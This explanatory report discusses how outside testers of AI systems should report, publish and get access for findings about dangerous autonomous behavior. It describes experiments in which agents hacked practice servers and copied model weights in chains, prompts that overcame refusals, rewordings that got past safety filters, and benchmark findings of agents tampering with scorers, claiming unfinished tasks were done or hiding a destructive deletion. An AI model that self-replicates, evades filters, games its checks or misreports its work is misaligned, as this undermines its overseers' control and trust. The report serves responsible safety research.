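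Withholding a finding about an open-weight model for ninety days would not fix the copies people already have. A shorter delay might still help the services that host the model, the companies that build products on it, and the owners of systems it could attack. The right delay depends on who, if anyone, could do something useful with the time.

### Who takes reports in late 2026?

Many AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues for the 2026 survey didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. There is little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A tester who wants several companies to know therefore has to tell each of them.

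#### Developers

Each large developer has several reporting channels, but the bounty programs exclude most findings about model behavior. A researcher who saw Claude try to escape unprompted would have to write to the safety issues mailbox listed in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, because the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepts only universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Anthropic does not promise a reply on either page.

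Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 among the Forum's members, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. This could solve the problem of telling many developers at once, at least for those six.

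Outsiders have no way to submit a report directly to the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February update, describes a plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A university team would still have to ask a member to pass on the team's report.

#### Government institutes and coordinators

An outsider can report a finding to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have staff with the expertise to judge the report, but neither has a legal duty to answer or the power to order a fix. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's products and has begun to handle flaws in AI systems. However, its process is designed for vulnerabilities, so it may well decline a report that a model sometimes resists shutdown.

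#### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report such incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

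The definition of an incident leaves out almost everything that testers find. It covers cases where a person is hurt because someone tampered with or stole a model's weights, or because developers lost control of a model. It also covers harm caused by a catastrophic risk. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which describes many propensity tests. Even the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only as deception of the developer, if at all.

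The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish that number, so a tester may not know whether a model is covered. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights.

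Signatories also agree to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. The code doesn't give those people a right to a reply, but a message from them can have legal consequences for the developer, because the five days begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A tester with evidence of a real breach should therefore report it in writing and keep a dated copy. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

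| Channel | Can an outsider use it? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's mailbox or bounty | Yes, though most findings about behavior earn no bounty | No general legal duty |
| CERT/CC | Yes, for vulnerabilities in any company's products | No, it can decline a case |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | By writing to them | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only through a member | No |
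| California's portal | Yes, for critical safety incidents | No, review of public reports is optional |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for serious incidents | No duty under the code to reply to the sender |

#### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a web form, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a standard report, which the reporter can download or send to selected developers, coordinators and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centers that would route reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3". Both would save testers a lot of repetitive work. They would also reveal unfixed flaws to more people, which is how the Spectre embargo failed, so testers should choose recipients carefully.

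### What a usable report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name isn't enough to identify the system being reported. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API, or other companies' products such as Cursor. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free text box. The survey compared the forms on about 30 kinds of information but didn't include the number of attempts, which is one of the first things a recipient needs to know about a behavioral finding.

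| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, dates of the test and route of access |
| Harness | Software, tools and permissions, with any limits on time or steps |
| Instructions | The full prompt and standing instructions, including anything that might have suggested the behavior |
| Attempts | Every run, including refusals, crashes and runs left out of the analysis |
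| Success rate | The count, the definition of success and the range of uncertainty |
| Comparison | The rate without the suspected trigger |
| Transcripts | Complete logs of the runs that showed the behavior and a sample of the others |
| Effects | Any outside system the agent reached, with times |
| Disclosure | Who else knows, and when the tester plans to publish |

The count should include refusals because they can greatly change the success rate, as they did for GPT-5.4 in Palisade's study. The range of uncertainty matters most for rare behaviors. A result of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a developer that measures 1% hasn't refuted the report.

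Recipients also said in the survey that they need to know whether the reporter has made the finding public or is about to. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include this question.

A tester shouldn't delay a report to look for the cause of the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigating causes properly requires running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. An outsider usually can't do any of this. The EU code likewise lets developers leave the root cause out of their first report.

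### How urgent is a finding?

The existing deadlines are hard to compare because CERT/CC and Project Zero set how long to wait before publication, while California and the EU set how soon developers must report an incident to an authority. The California and EU rules apply only to developers.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days to publication | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw |
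| Project Zero | 90 days to fix, then up to 30 before publication | 7 days to fix if attackers are using the flaw |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days to report | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health or property, 10 for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure |

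None of these rules sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous tendency that has appeared only in a test. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the sharing of near misses and other early warnings voluntary. It argues that overly broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the serious ones. Its members would benefit from fewer duties, but its point about volume is fair.

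The FLARE-AI form starts with two simpler questions, whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers are enough to separate the following three cases, although the suggested time limits for each are only a starting point.

#### A copy now running on a stranger's machine

This is an emergency, and every official deadline is too long. Palisade's chain of copies reached its fourth machine in under three hours. The tester should stop all related runs, save the logs, and immediately telephone the machine's owner and the company that hosts it. If the agent depends on a closed model, the tester should also call the developer, who can cut off access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do much less.

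The tester shouldn't log in to the stranger's machine to delete the copy without the owner's permission. That would be a second unauthorized access, this time intentional, and it could destroy evidence. If the tester can't identify the owner, the hosting company or the national computer emergency team may be able to. Every hour spent waiting for legal advice before calling could add to the damage and make the tester look more negligent, even though the call amounts to admitting that the experiment got out. The tester should tell the police and the developer the same day, but a report through California's portal can wait until the copy has stopped.

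#### A reproducible capability in a released model

Suppose an agent built on a newly released closed model takes over a common type of web server in 60 of 100 runs, all inside a closed network. No one has been hurt, but a criminal could already do the same thing. The tester should tell the developer within a day or two, because the developer may be able to improve its filters and look for similar activity among its customers. The tester should also tell UK AISI or CAISI at the same time, since they can check unreleased models for the same ability.

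If the agent exploited a previously unknown hole, that is an ordinary software vulnerability, and the maker of the server software should get the usual 45 or 90 days to fix it. If it exploited familiar mistakes, there may be no patch to wait for, and a long delay in disclosure mostly keeps operators of such servers from preparing. Forty-five days seems a reasonable default for the finding about the model, with an extension if the developer can name a specific change it is making. For an open-weight model, two weeks might be enough for the developer to check the facts and for hosting services to prepare.

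#### A rare tendency seen in a simulation

The researcher with the dummy weights has found something that has harmed no one and is of little use to a criminal, so there is little reason for secrecy or haste. The developer should still hear first, because only the developer can search its records for the same behavior in real use. A month would give the developer time to run the test on a larger scale and correct any errors. The researcher could then publish, whether or not the developer has replied.

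The case becomes urgent if that search finds a real attempt. If an agent had moved real weights, a developer that has signed the EU code would have to report it within five days. A blocked attempt would be a near miss, which developers must report under the code only if it appears to be connected with a serious incident.

### Do government channels bury findings?

Some researchers may hesitate to report to a government because the finding could then never become public. California's law gives them some reason to worry, since the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests and even legislators may see redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but the law calls for anonymized and aggregated information (Counsel Stack), so readers may not learn which company's model was involved. The EU's AI Office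 must also keep developers' reports confidential.

A government may also want to use a finding. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but in May the WannaCry worm used the stolen tool to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. A harness that reliably breaks into servers could be just as attractive to an intelligence agency.

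But private channels are no more open, since developers rarely publish the reports they receive and the Frontier Model Forum shares information confidentially. Some secrecy is also necessary, because a full report may contain working attack tools. A government can also do things a tester can't, such as warning hospitals or power companies without telling everyone else.

The confidentiality rules in California's law apply to the state's copy of a report, so they don't stop a tester from publishing the same finding. Testers should avoid making a government office the only recipient, and should give every recipient a publication date. A tester could also follow Project Zero's early-notice practice by announcing, within a week of reporting, that a named developer has received a report about a named model. The announcement would give the deadline but no details of the finding. People would then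 know to ask about the finding if it were never published.

A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to disclose a finding. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of any such agreement before reporting a vulnerability.

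## What should be published, and what held back?

Once the people who can act on a finding know about it, the tester has to decide how much everyone else should see. The tester can announce only the result, publish everything someone would need to repeat the experiment, or, as most do, choose something in between. When Palisade reported that a model had copied itself to another server, it put nearly everything needed to repeat the experiment online.

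### Five levels of release

| What the tester releases | What a critic can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding and its rate | Compare it with other results, but not check it | The knowledge that the attack can work |
| A description of the setup | Judge how realistic the targets were and what help the model had | A rough plan |
| Transcripts | Recount the results and see why runs failed | Worked examples, including the commands that succeeded |
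| Prompts | See exactly what the model was told and try other wordings | Wording that a model obeys, ready to paste |
| Working harness code | Repeat the experiment and change one part at a time | A tool that may need only a new target |

The danger doesn't always increase down the table. An attacker learns nothing from a transcript in which an agent exploits a textbook mistake, but a transcript that contains an unknown flaw in real software may be more dangerous to publish than any harness.

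A good test for each item is how much it would help an attacker do something that was previously impossible or much harder. An alarming subject doesn't justify withholding information that is already in standard security textbooks. Benefits to critics can be judged the same way, by what the item adds. If a description of the setup already answers a critic's question, publishing the code adds little.

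### Why critics need the details

The setup of a test for dangerous behavior may have produced the result, and often readers can learn this only from the details. Air and colleagues describe the network between their two machines as isolated. But in one of their published prompts, they tell the agent that the target has internet access, which explains how some agents could download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face. Someone who read only a summary would probably assume that neither machine could reach the internet.

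Their transcripts are useful for similar reasons. The researchers tried 22 versions of the prompt and pooled the results. They report that the Qwen models refused less when the prompt presented the task differently, but they give no rates for each version. Anyone can calculate these rates from the transcripts. The researchers also attribute most of the late failures to technical trouble, such as a file transfer timing out, "rather than capability limits". That is a generous reading, since a more capable agent might have dealt with the timeout, and a critic can check it only by reading the transcripts of the failed runs.

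Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to present themselves well. *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model* (Pearl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that for most of its history its disclosures of misbehavior were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Companies typically waited as long as they saw fit, then reported several incidents together. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. For example, companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

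Outside testers can overstate too, since a nonprofit that looks for dangers benefits when people pay attention to them. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His group's study gives that claim little support, because it used direct orders and weak targets. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly could make that specific criticism because Palisade had described its targets.

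True warnings may also fail to convince people if nobody can check them. In the same article, Landymore dismisses Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos model as fearmongering and hype. More public evidence might not have changed Landymore's mind, but without it readers had to choose whether to believe Anthropic or Landymore.

### Reasons to hold back

Working code reduces the time and skill an attacker needs. This matters especially for agents because a good harness can make up for a weak model. Air and colleagues cite work by AISLE, a security company, in which small open-weight models with well-built harnesses matched frontier models on some hacking tasks. The experts Live Science interviewed worried less about rogue models than about criminals who use agents to automate known techniques. Those criminals would benefit most from a ready-made harness, and no developer could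 cut off their access if they ran it with an open-weight model.

Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) that allows it to withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when they concern open-weight models or other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Transluce may also tell the developer more than it tells the public.

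A second reason is that published tests can end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers may score higher on a capability test than its abilities warrant. A propensity test may instead understate the danger, because a model that recognizes the scenario may behave well only there. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of inflated capability scores.

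An agent with internet access can look up published solutions even if it never trained on them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, checked transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks. It found that GPT-5 had solved a task by finding a solution online in three cases, and o3 in one. Four cases is few, but the same could happen with any published replication test that allows internet access.

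Testers can limit this damage without keeping everything secret. They can publish a few examples and keep the rest, or release the whole test when they retire it. Transluce may withhold some of the inputs that trigger a flaw so it can later check the developer's fix. Testers can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find documents containing the test and leave them out of training, though this only works if developers search for it.

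Another worry is that alarming summaries spread faster than the evidence behind them. Palisade's release included a public simulator that, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, shows what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as they did in the experiment. That assumption is very doubtful, because the measured rates come from servers built to be hacked. But this is a better argument for careful wording than for secrecy, since withholding the harness code would not have made the simulator's assumption more realistic.

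### The argument over working exploits

Software security researchers have argued about what to publish since at least the 1990s. Those who published working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, said that vendors ignored problems nobody could demonstrate. An exploit also lets the owner of a system check whether it is vulnerable and whether a patch works. Critics replied that the same program lets attackers break in without understanding the flaw.

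The critics had a strong example in the Slammer worm. In July 2002 Microsoft patched a flaw in its SQL Server database software, and shortly afterwards David Litchfield, who had found it, presented exploit code at a security conference. In January 2003 someone used that code as a template for Slammer, which infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and disrupted cash machines and an emergency call center. The patch was six months old by then, but many owners hadn't installed it.

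A case from 2021 was harder to judge. On March 2, Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in its Exchange email server that hackers were already exploiting. About a week later, a researcher posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, and GitHub removed it within hours. Many security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. At least ten hacking groups were already using the flaws, so the code gave skilled attackers very little. But tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched, and less skilled attackers could have used the code against those servers. GitHub changed its rules that June and now explicitly allows exploit code for research, but it may restrict access to code that people are using in a widespread attack.

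Neither side won outright. Penetration testers and criminals both routinely use free collections of exploits such as Metasploit. Many researchers now explain a flaw once there is a patch and wait longer before releasing working code, if they release it at all.

That compromise depends on a patch, and a model's tendency may never be patched. Testers can still assess the marginal gain from publishing an AI harness by asking who already has the same ability and how many exposed systems the harness would work against, as GitHub's critics did in 2021.

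### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 by then had died, though the virus rarely spread from person to person.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two bird flu papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers were supposed to get them privately. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details confidential. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts concluded that nobody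 could set one up quickly, and they favored publishing the full papers after a delay.

The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods and mutations included.

The review did improve the public's understanding of the result, which may have been the most useful outcome of the six months. Fouchier had reportedly called his virus one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. The revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of it.

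Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper. This is weak evidence that publishing was safe, since very few people could use the papers to make the virus, and anyone who tried might keep it secret. Slammer appeared within six months of Litchfield's talk because adapting a program takes far less skill than growing a modified virus. Adapting harness code also takes far less skill, so the absence of a bird flu attack shouldn't reassure anyone about to publish a harness.

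The lesson from the bird flu case is to arrange private access before deciding to withhold anything. An AI tester could, for instance, agree in advance with UK AISI or another evaluator that it will receive the complete materials and try to repeat the result. The public would then have a second opinion on the finding even if the code stayed private.

### What Palisade released

Air and colleagues made almost everything public. They released the code for the vulnerable web applications, the configuration of the test machines, the setup scripts and the full prompts. They published transcripts of the runs separately. The paper's appendix also contains complete examples of prompts, including the one that makes each new copy start the next. The Qwen models and the two harnesses that ran them were already free to download.

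The paper doesn't name anything the researchers withheld. It also gives no reason for the release and doesn't mention whether they told Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI beforehand, or whether any of them replied. Palisade may have thought hard about the risks, but readers can't tell from the paper.

Most of the release would help an attacker very little. The web applications are practice targets with deliberate vulnerabilities, so breaking into them doesn't help with anyone else's server. The setup scripts do what many guides to running an open-weight model already explain. The prompts state a goal in ordinary language and contain no exploit code. They include wordings that overcame some models' refusals, but the models refused so inconsistently that a determined person would probably have found such wordings within a day.

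The prompt for the chain of copies is the best candidate for withholding, because someone with little skill could paste it in and start a process that continues by itself. The process still wouldn't get far, because the attacker would first have to find suitable servers with GPUs. Withholding the prompt would also have left critics with incomplete transcripts, since Palisade would have had to cut it from those too.

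On balance, the release seems defensible for May 2026. But nobody can take it back, and a better open-weight model will be able to do more with the same prompt. A tester should therefore judge a release by the models likely to exist in a year or two as well as those in the study.

The same reasoning could lead to a different answer for a stronger tool. An attacker would gain much more from the harness Guan and colleagues built for their worm than from Palisade's scripts, because the harness compensates for knowledge that small models lack. For such a tool, it is better to publish the description, the results and edited transcripts, and to let a few qualified groups test the code privately.

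Whatever testers decide, they should explain in a paragraph of the paper what they held back, why, and whom they consulted. The paragraph would take an hour to write and would let others argue with the decision.

### RepliBench and the Gray Swan tracker

UK AISI released less about its own replication tests. *RepliBench*, the institute's public account of the benchmark, describes the four areas, gives example tasks, such as getting a model's weights past security measures of various strengths, and reports how well the models did. UK AISI built the tests with Inspect, its free evaluation software, but the account doesn't announce a release of the task code.

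Withholding details seems reasonable for tasks that include fooling an identity check with a forged document, because working solutions would help ordinary fraudsters. It also keeps the tasks out of training data, which matters because some models already identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue. Others claimed to have finished a task without doing anything.

When code is held back, outsiders have to take a lot on trust. For example, UK AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a figure caption. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as a later version of the benchmark, but someone with the code could count the tasks. UK AISI does at least say that passing every task wouldn't prove that a model can replicate.

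Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has taken a third approach. On December 1, 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that covers 17 benchmarks and names each model and its developer. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

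Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which keeps it from quietly dropping those a client dislikes. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. These cheating rates help companies choose an agent and are almost useless to attackers. The tracker's figures on hijacking are a little more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to find the models that are easiest to take over, but warning the companies that rely on those models probably matters more.

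But when test items are private, readers can't check what counts as cheating. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Some people would call that carelessness. If many of the 25 scenarios are like this one, a high score measures something other than a habit of fooling the scorer.

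The differences between the top models are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between that and 62.8% is surely real, but the order among the best few could easily change in a second round. Faisal mentions the wide ranges but also writes that Astra cheated in "just 0.8% of scenarios". That description is wrong, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is only a fifth of one scenario. Gray Swan's figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

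Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its written conflict-of-interest policy helps, but letting an outside evaluator inspect the private scenarios would help more.

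### What a public claim should state

There is no agreed reporting standard yet for tests of dangerous autonomous behavior. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes from government bodies in ten jurisdictions, but it doesn't cover propensity tests or most tests of agents. Parts of it still suit tests of dangerous autonomous behavior well. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also consider including a human or AI baseline, so that readers can tell whether a score is high or low.

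METR put other useful facts at the front of its report on the Hugging Face break-in, such as who paid and what was out of scope. That report and the better studies suggest that any public claim, even in a press release, should include at least five items. The table applies them to Palisade's most quoted result, the 81% success rate of Claude Opus 4.6.

| What to state | Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's study |
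|---|---|
| What the model was told | To break into a named server, start a Qwen model there, and not stop until it worked |
| Number of attempts | 40 |
| All results | 29 working copies, 7 failures and 4 refusals |
| Baseline | Claude Opus 4, nine months older, made 2 copies in 36 attempts |
| Developer's reply | None in the paper |

The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing a model with an older one shows how fast a capability is growing, while a claim about unprompted behavior needs a comparison without the suspected trigger. O'Reilly's remark that malware has copied itself for decades suggests a third baseline, an ordinary program attacking the same servers. Palisade didn't run that comparison, so its study can't show how much an attacker gains by using a language model.

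Developers should be able to reply briefly to a tester's findings, but not to block publication. A tester can ask for comment by a stated date, then publish the reply or note that none came. The developer may point out a real mistake, such as the use of an outdated model version, and readers can judge weak excuses for themselves.

These five items can change a headline considerably. Euronews ran the story under the headline "AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines" (Min, 2026). With the missing facts, the headline for Opus 4.6 would be something like "Told to hack a practice server, Claude installed another company's AI model there in 29 of 40 attempts". This version leaves out "self-replicate" because Claude never copied itself. For a model that did, the headline would be "Told to copy itself to a practice server, a small Chinese AI model succeeded in 16 of 59 attempts".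 Both are still news, but a reader who combines the 81% with "self-replicate" is mixing results from two different models.

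## Who counts as a good-faith tester, and who should decide?

Safe harbors and research exemptions protect people who test in good faith, so someone has to decide who qualifies. When people test a closed model through an ordinary account, an automated filter makes the first decision, based on little besides their prompts.

### Why filters stop testers

When a tester and a criminal type the same prompt, a filter that stops the criminal also stops the tester. A better filter can't solve this, because the difference lies in facts outside the prompt, such as who owns the machine under attack and what happens to the results.

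Much more ordinary work can also set off the filters. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool for managing code. During the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team asked Claude models to analyze the attackers' commands, and the models largely refused. The team switched to running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026).

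The same article describes an exercise at the security company ExtraHop, where many models refused to investigate an attack on a known Windows flaw. Most of them completed the job once the staff described odd network traffic instead of naming the flaw, a change that an attacker can make just as easily.

A filter can also spoil a test by sending requests to a different model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A tester who overlooked the switch would attribute Opus 4.8's behavior to Fable 5.

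Companies therefore add a slower check of the applicant. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site run by an independent researcher, describes getting Claude's help with the same worm as before, after Anthropic had approved the researcher's application. The automatic filter stops anything that looks risky, while the review covers the applicant's identity, published work and stated purpose.

### How companies vet people in late 2026

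OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. By April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on October 6, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming flaws, and an individual can apply with a photo ID. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, but only organizations can apply. A testing firm can qualify through a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration that is at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services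 and evidence of recent work. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review applications.

Two other programs offer different kinds of access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions less restricted models. Anthropic's program for outside AI safety researchers offered about $1,000 in free credit in 2025 but kept the usage policy in force, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

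| Program | Who can join | What members get | Known numbers | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Fewer blocks on defensive work | No default limit on users; decision in about two days | Reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Fewer blocks on authorized attacks | Up to 75 users each; two-week target, currently exceeded | Reapply after seven days |
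| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Fewer blocks on tests of critical infrastructure | Up to 25 users each; no target time | Reapply after seven days |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organizations | Models that refuse less security work | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned | No retries or appeals, according to support staff |
| OpenAI life science program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Less restricted models for biology | Unknown | Unknown |
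| Anthropic researcher program | AI safety researchers | Free credit under the usual rules | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these programs fits tests of dangerous autonomous behavior very well. An independent researcher who wanted to repeat Palisade's replication experiment with Claude would probably need Red Team Access, because the agent has to exploit a server, but individuals can't apply for it. A university can apply, but the evidence that Anthropic requests suits penetration testers better than people who study how models behave. A specially adapted model can also be the wrong one to test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, so researchers couldn't use it to measure how often the GPT-5.4 that most customers use misbehaves.

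Applicants can also get different answers from different companies. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved him instantly while OpenAI's system repeatedly turned him down. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result. The researcher plausibly suspected a software bug, which would be a poor reason to exclude someone.

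Approval is also easy to lose. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may suspend a business customer if it considers this necessary for safety or its own business. The customer must also pay for third-party claims if someone uses the access in breach of the terms, and the usual limit on the customer's liability doesn't apply. This is a financial risk for a small nonprofit whose tests let an agent carry out attacks.

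### Protect anyone who follows the rules

Longpre and colleagues want developers to protect every researcher who follows published rules, with or without credentials. In a dispute, a court or another reviewer would examine what the researcher did. Chris Thompson, founder of the security conference Offensive AI Con, similarly wants more open access to the models themselves, with penalties for abuse, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026).

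The case for this position is that testers should be judged by their conduct. Credentials are indirect evidence of how someone will behave, while complete logs record what they did. Testers also don't have to ask a company's permission to criticize it, and can follow up an unexpected result the same evening. A summary of the proposal, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that strict rules discourage honest people from studying flaws that criminals exploit anyway.

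This approach would miss the fewest findings and cause the least delay. The risk of misuse depends on what the company grants. A promise not to sue gives a criminal no new ability, and a promise to keep the account open only gives them more time. A model without cyber filters would make them more capable of an attack, and the threat of a later penalty would do little to deter an anonymous attacker abroad. Longpre and colleagues ask for the two promises but not for the removal of filters.

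### Give reduced safeguards only to vetted people

OpenAI and Anthropic both take this position for their strongest cyber models. They check who someone is before removing a filter, then monitor what the person does. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI presents verification as a way to widen access, because without it the company would have to give everyone the same restricted model.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes perhaps the best argument for vetting, although it is about AI misuse in general. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare, partly because their long training also instills a code of ethics. AI gives people the ability without the training, so lack of skill no longer stops those who never learned the ethics. The argument is weaker for AI testing itself, because the field is young and has no long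 apprenticeship, and an ID check and a security certificate are much weaker evidence of character than medical school.

Vetting keeps out casual misuse but doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Vetted accounts are also attractive targets for theft. Anthropic seems to recognize this, since many of its security requirements concern passwords, login keys and devices.

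Missed findings are harder to see, because nobody ran the tests that would have produced them. Individuals can't get the access they need for some experiments, and an approved tester may hesitate to embarrass a company that can withdraw the approval. Delays range from days to months. Axios reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April. By early June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments.

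### Let an independent body decide

According to Begeek, security researcher Mark Dowd objects to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security. The Knight First Amendment Institute post proposes impartial review of applications to researcher access programs, with independent third parties taking part. If every developer accepted the reviewers' decisions, companies wouldn't disagree about whether a researcher can be trusted.

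Anthropic already delegates some of this judgment. One way to qualify for Red Team Access is to hold an accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or CHECK, a British government scheme. But Anthropic chooses which accreditations count and can still reject applicants who hold one.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has the most detailed plan, which borrows from all three positions. Its safe harbor would cover good-faith tests under disclosed rules of engagement. It would protect testers only if they could show that they had met the conditions, if necessary after a dispute began, so in practice they would need good logs. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. But they expect that with no protection at all, small auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, where outside checks are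 most useful.

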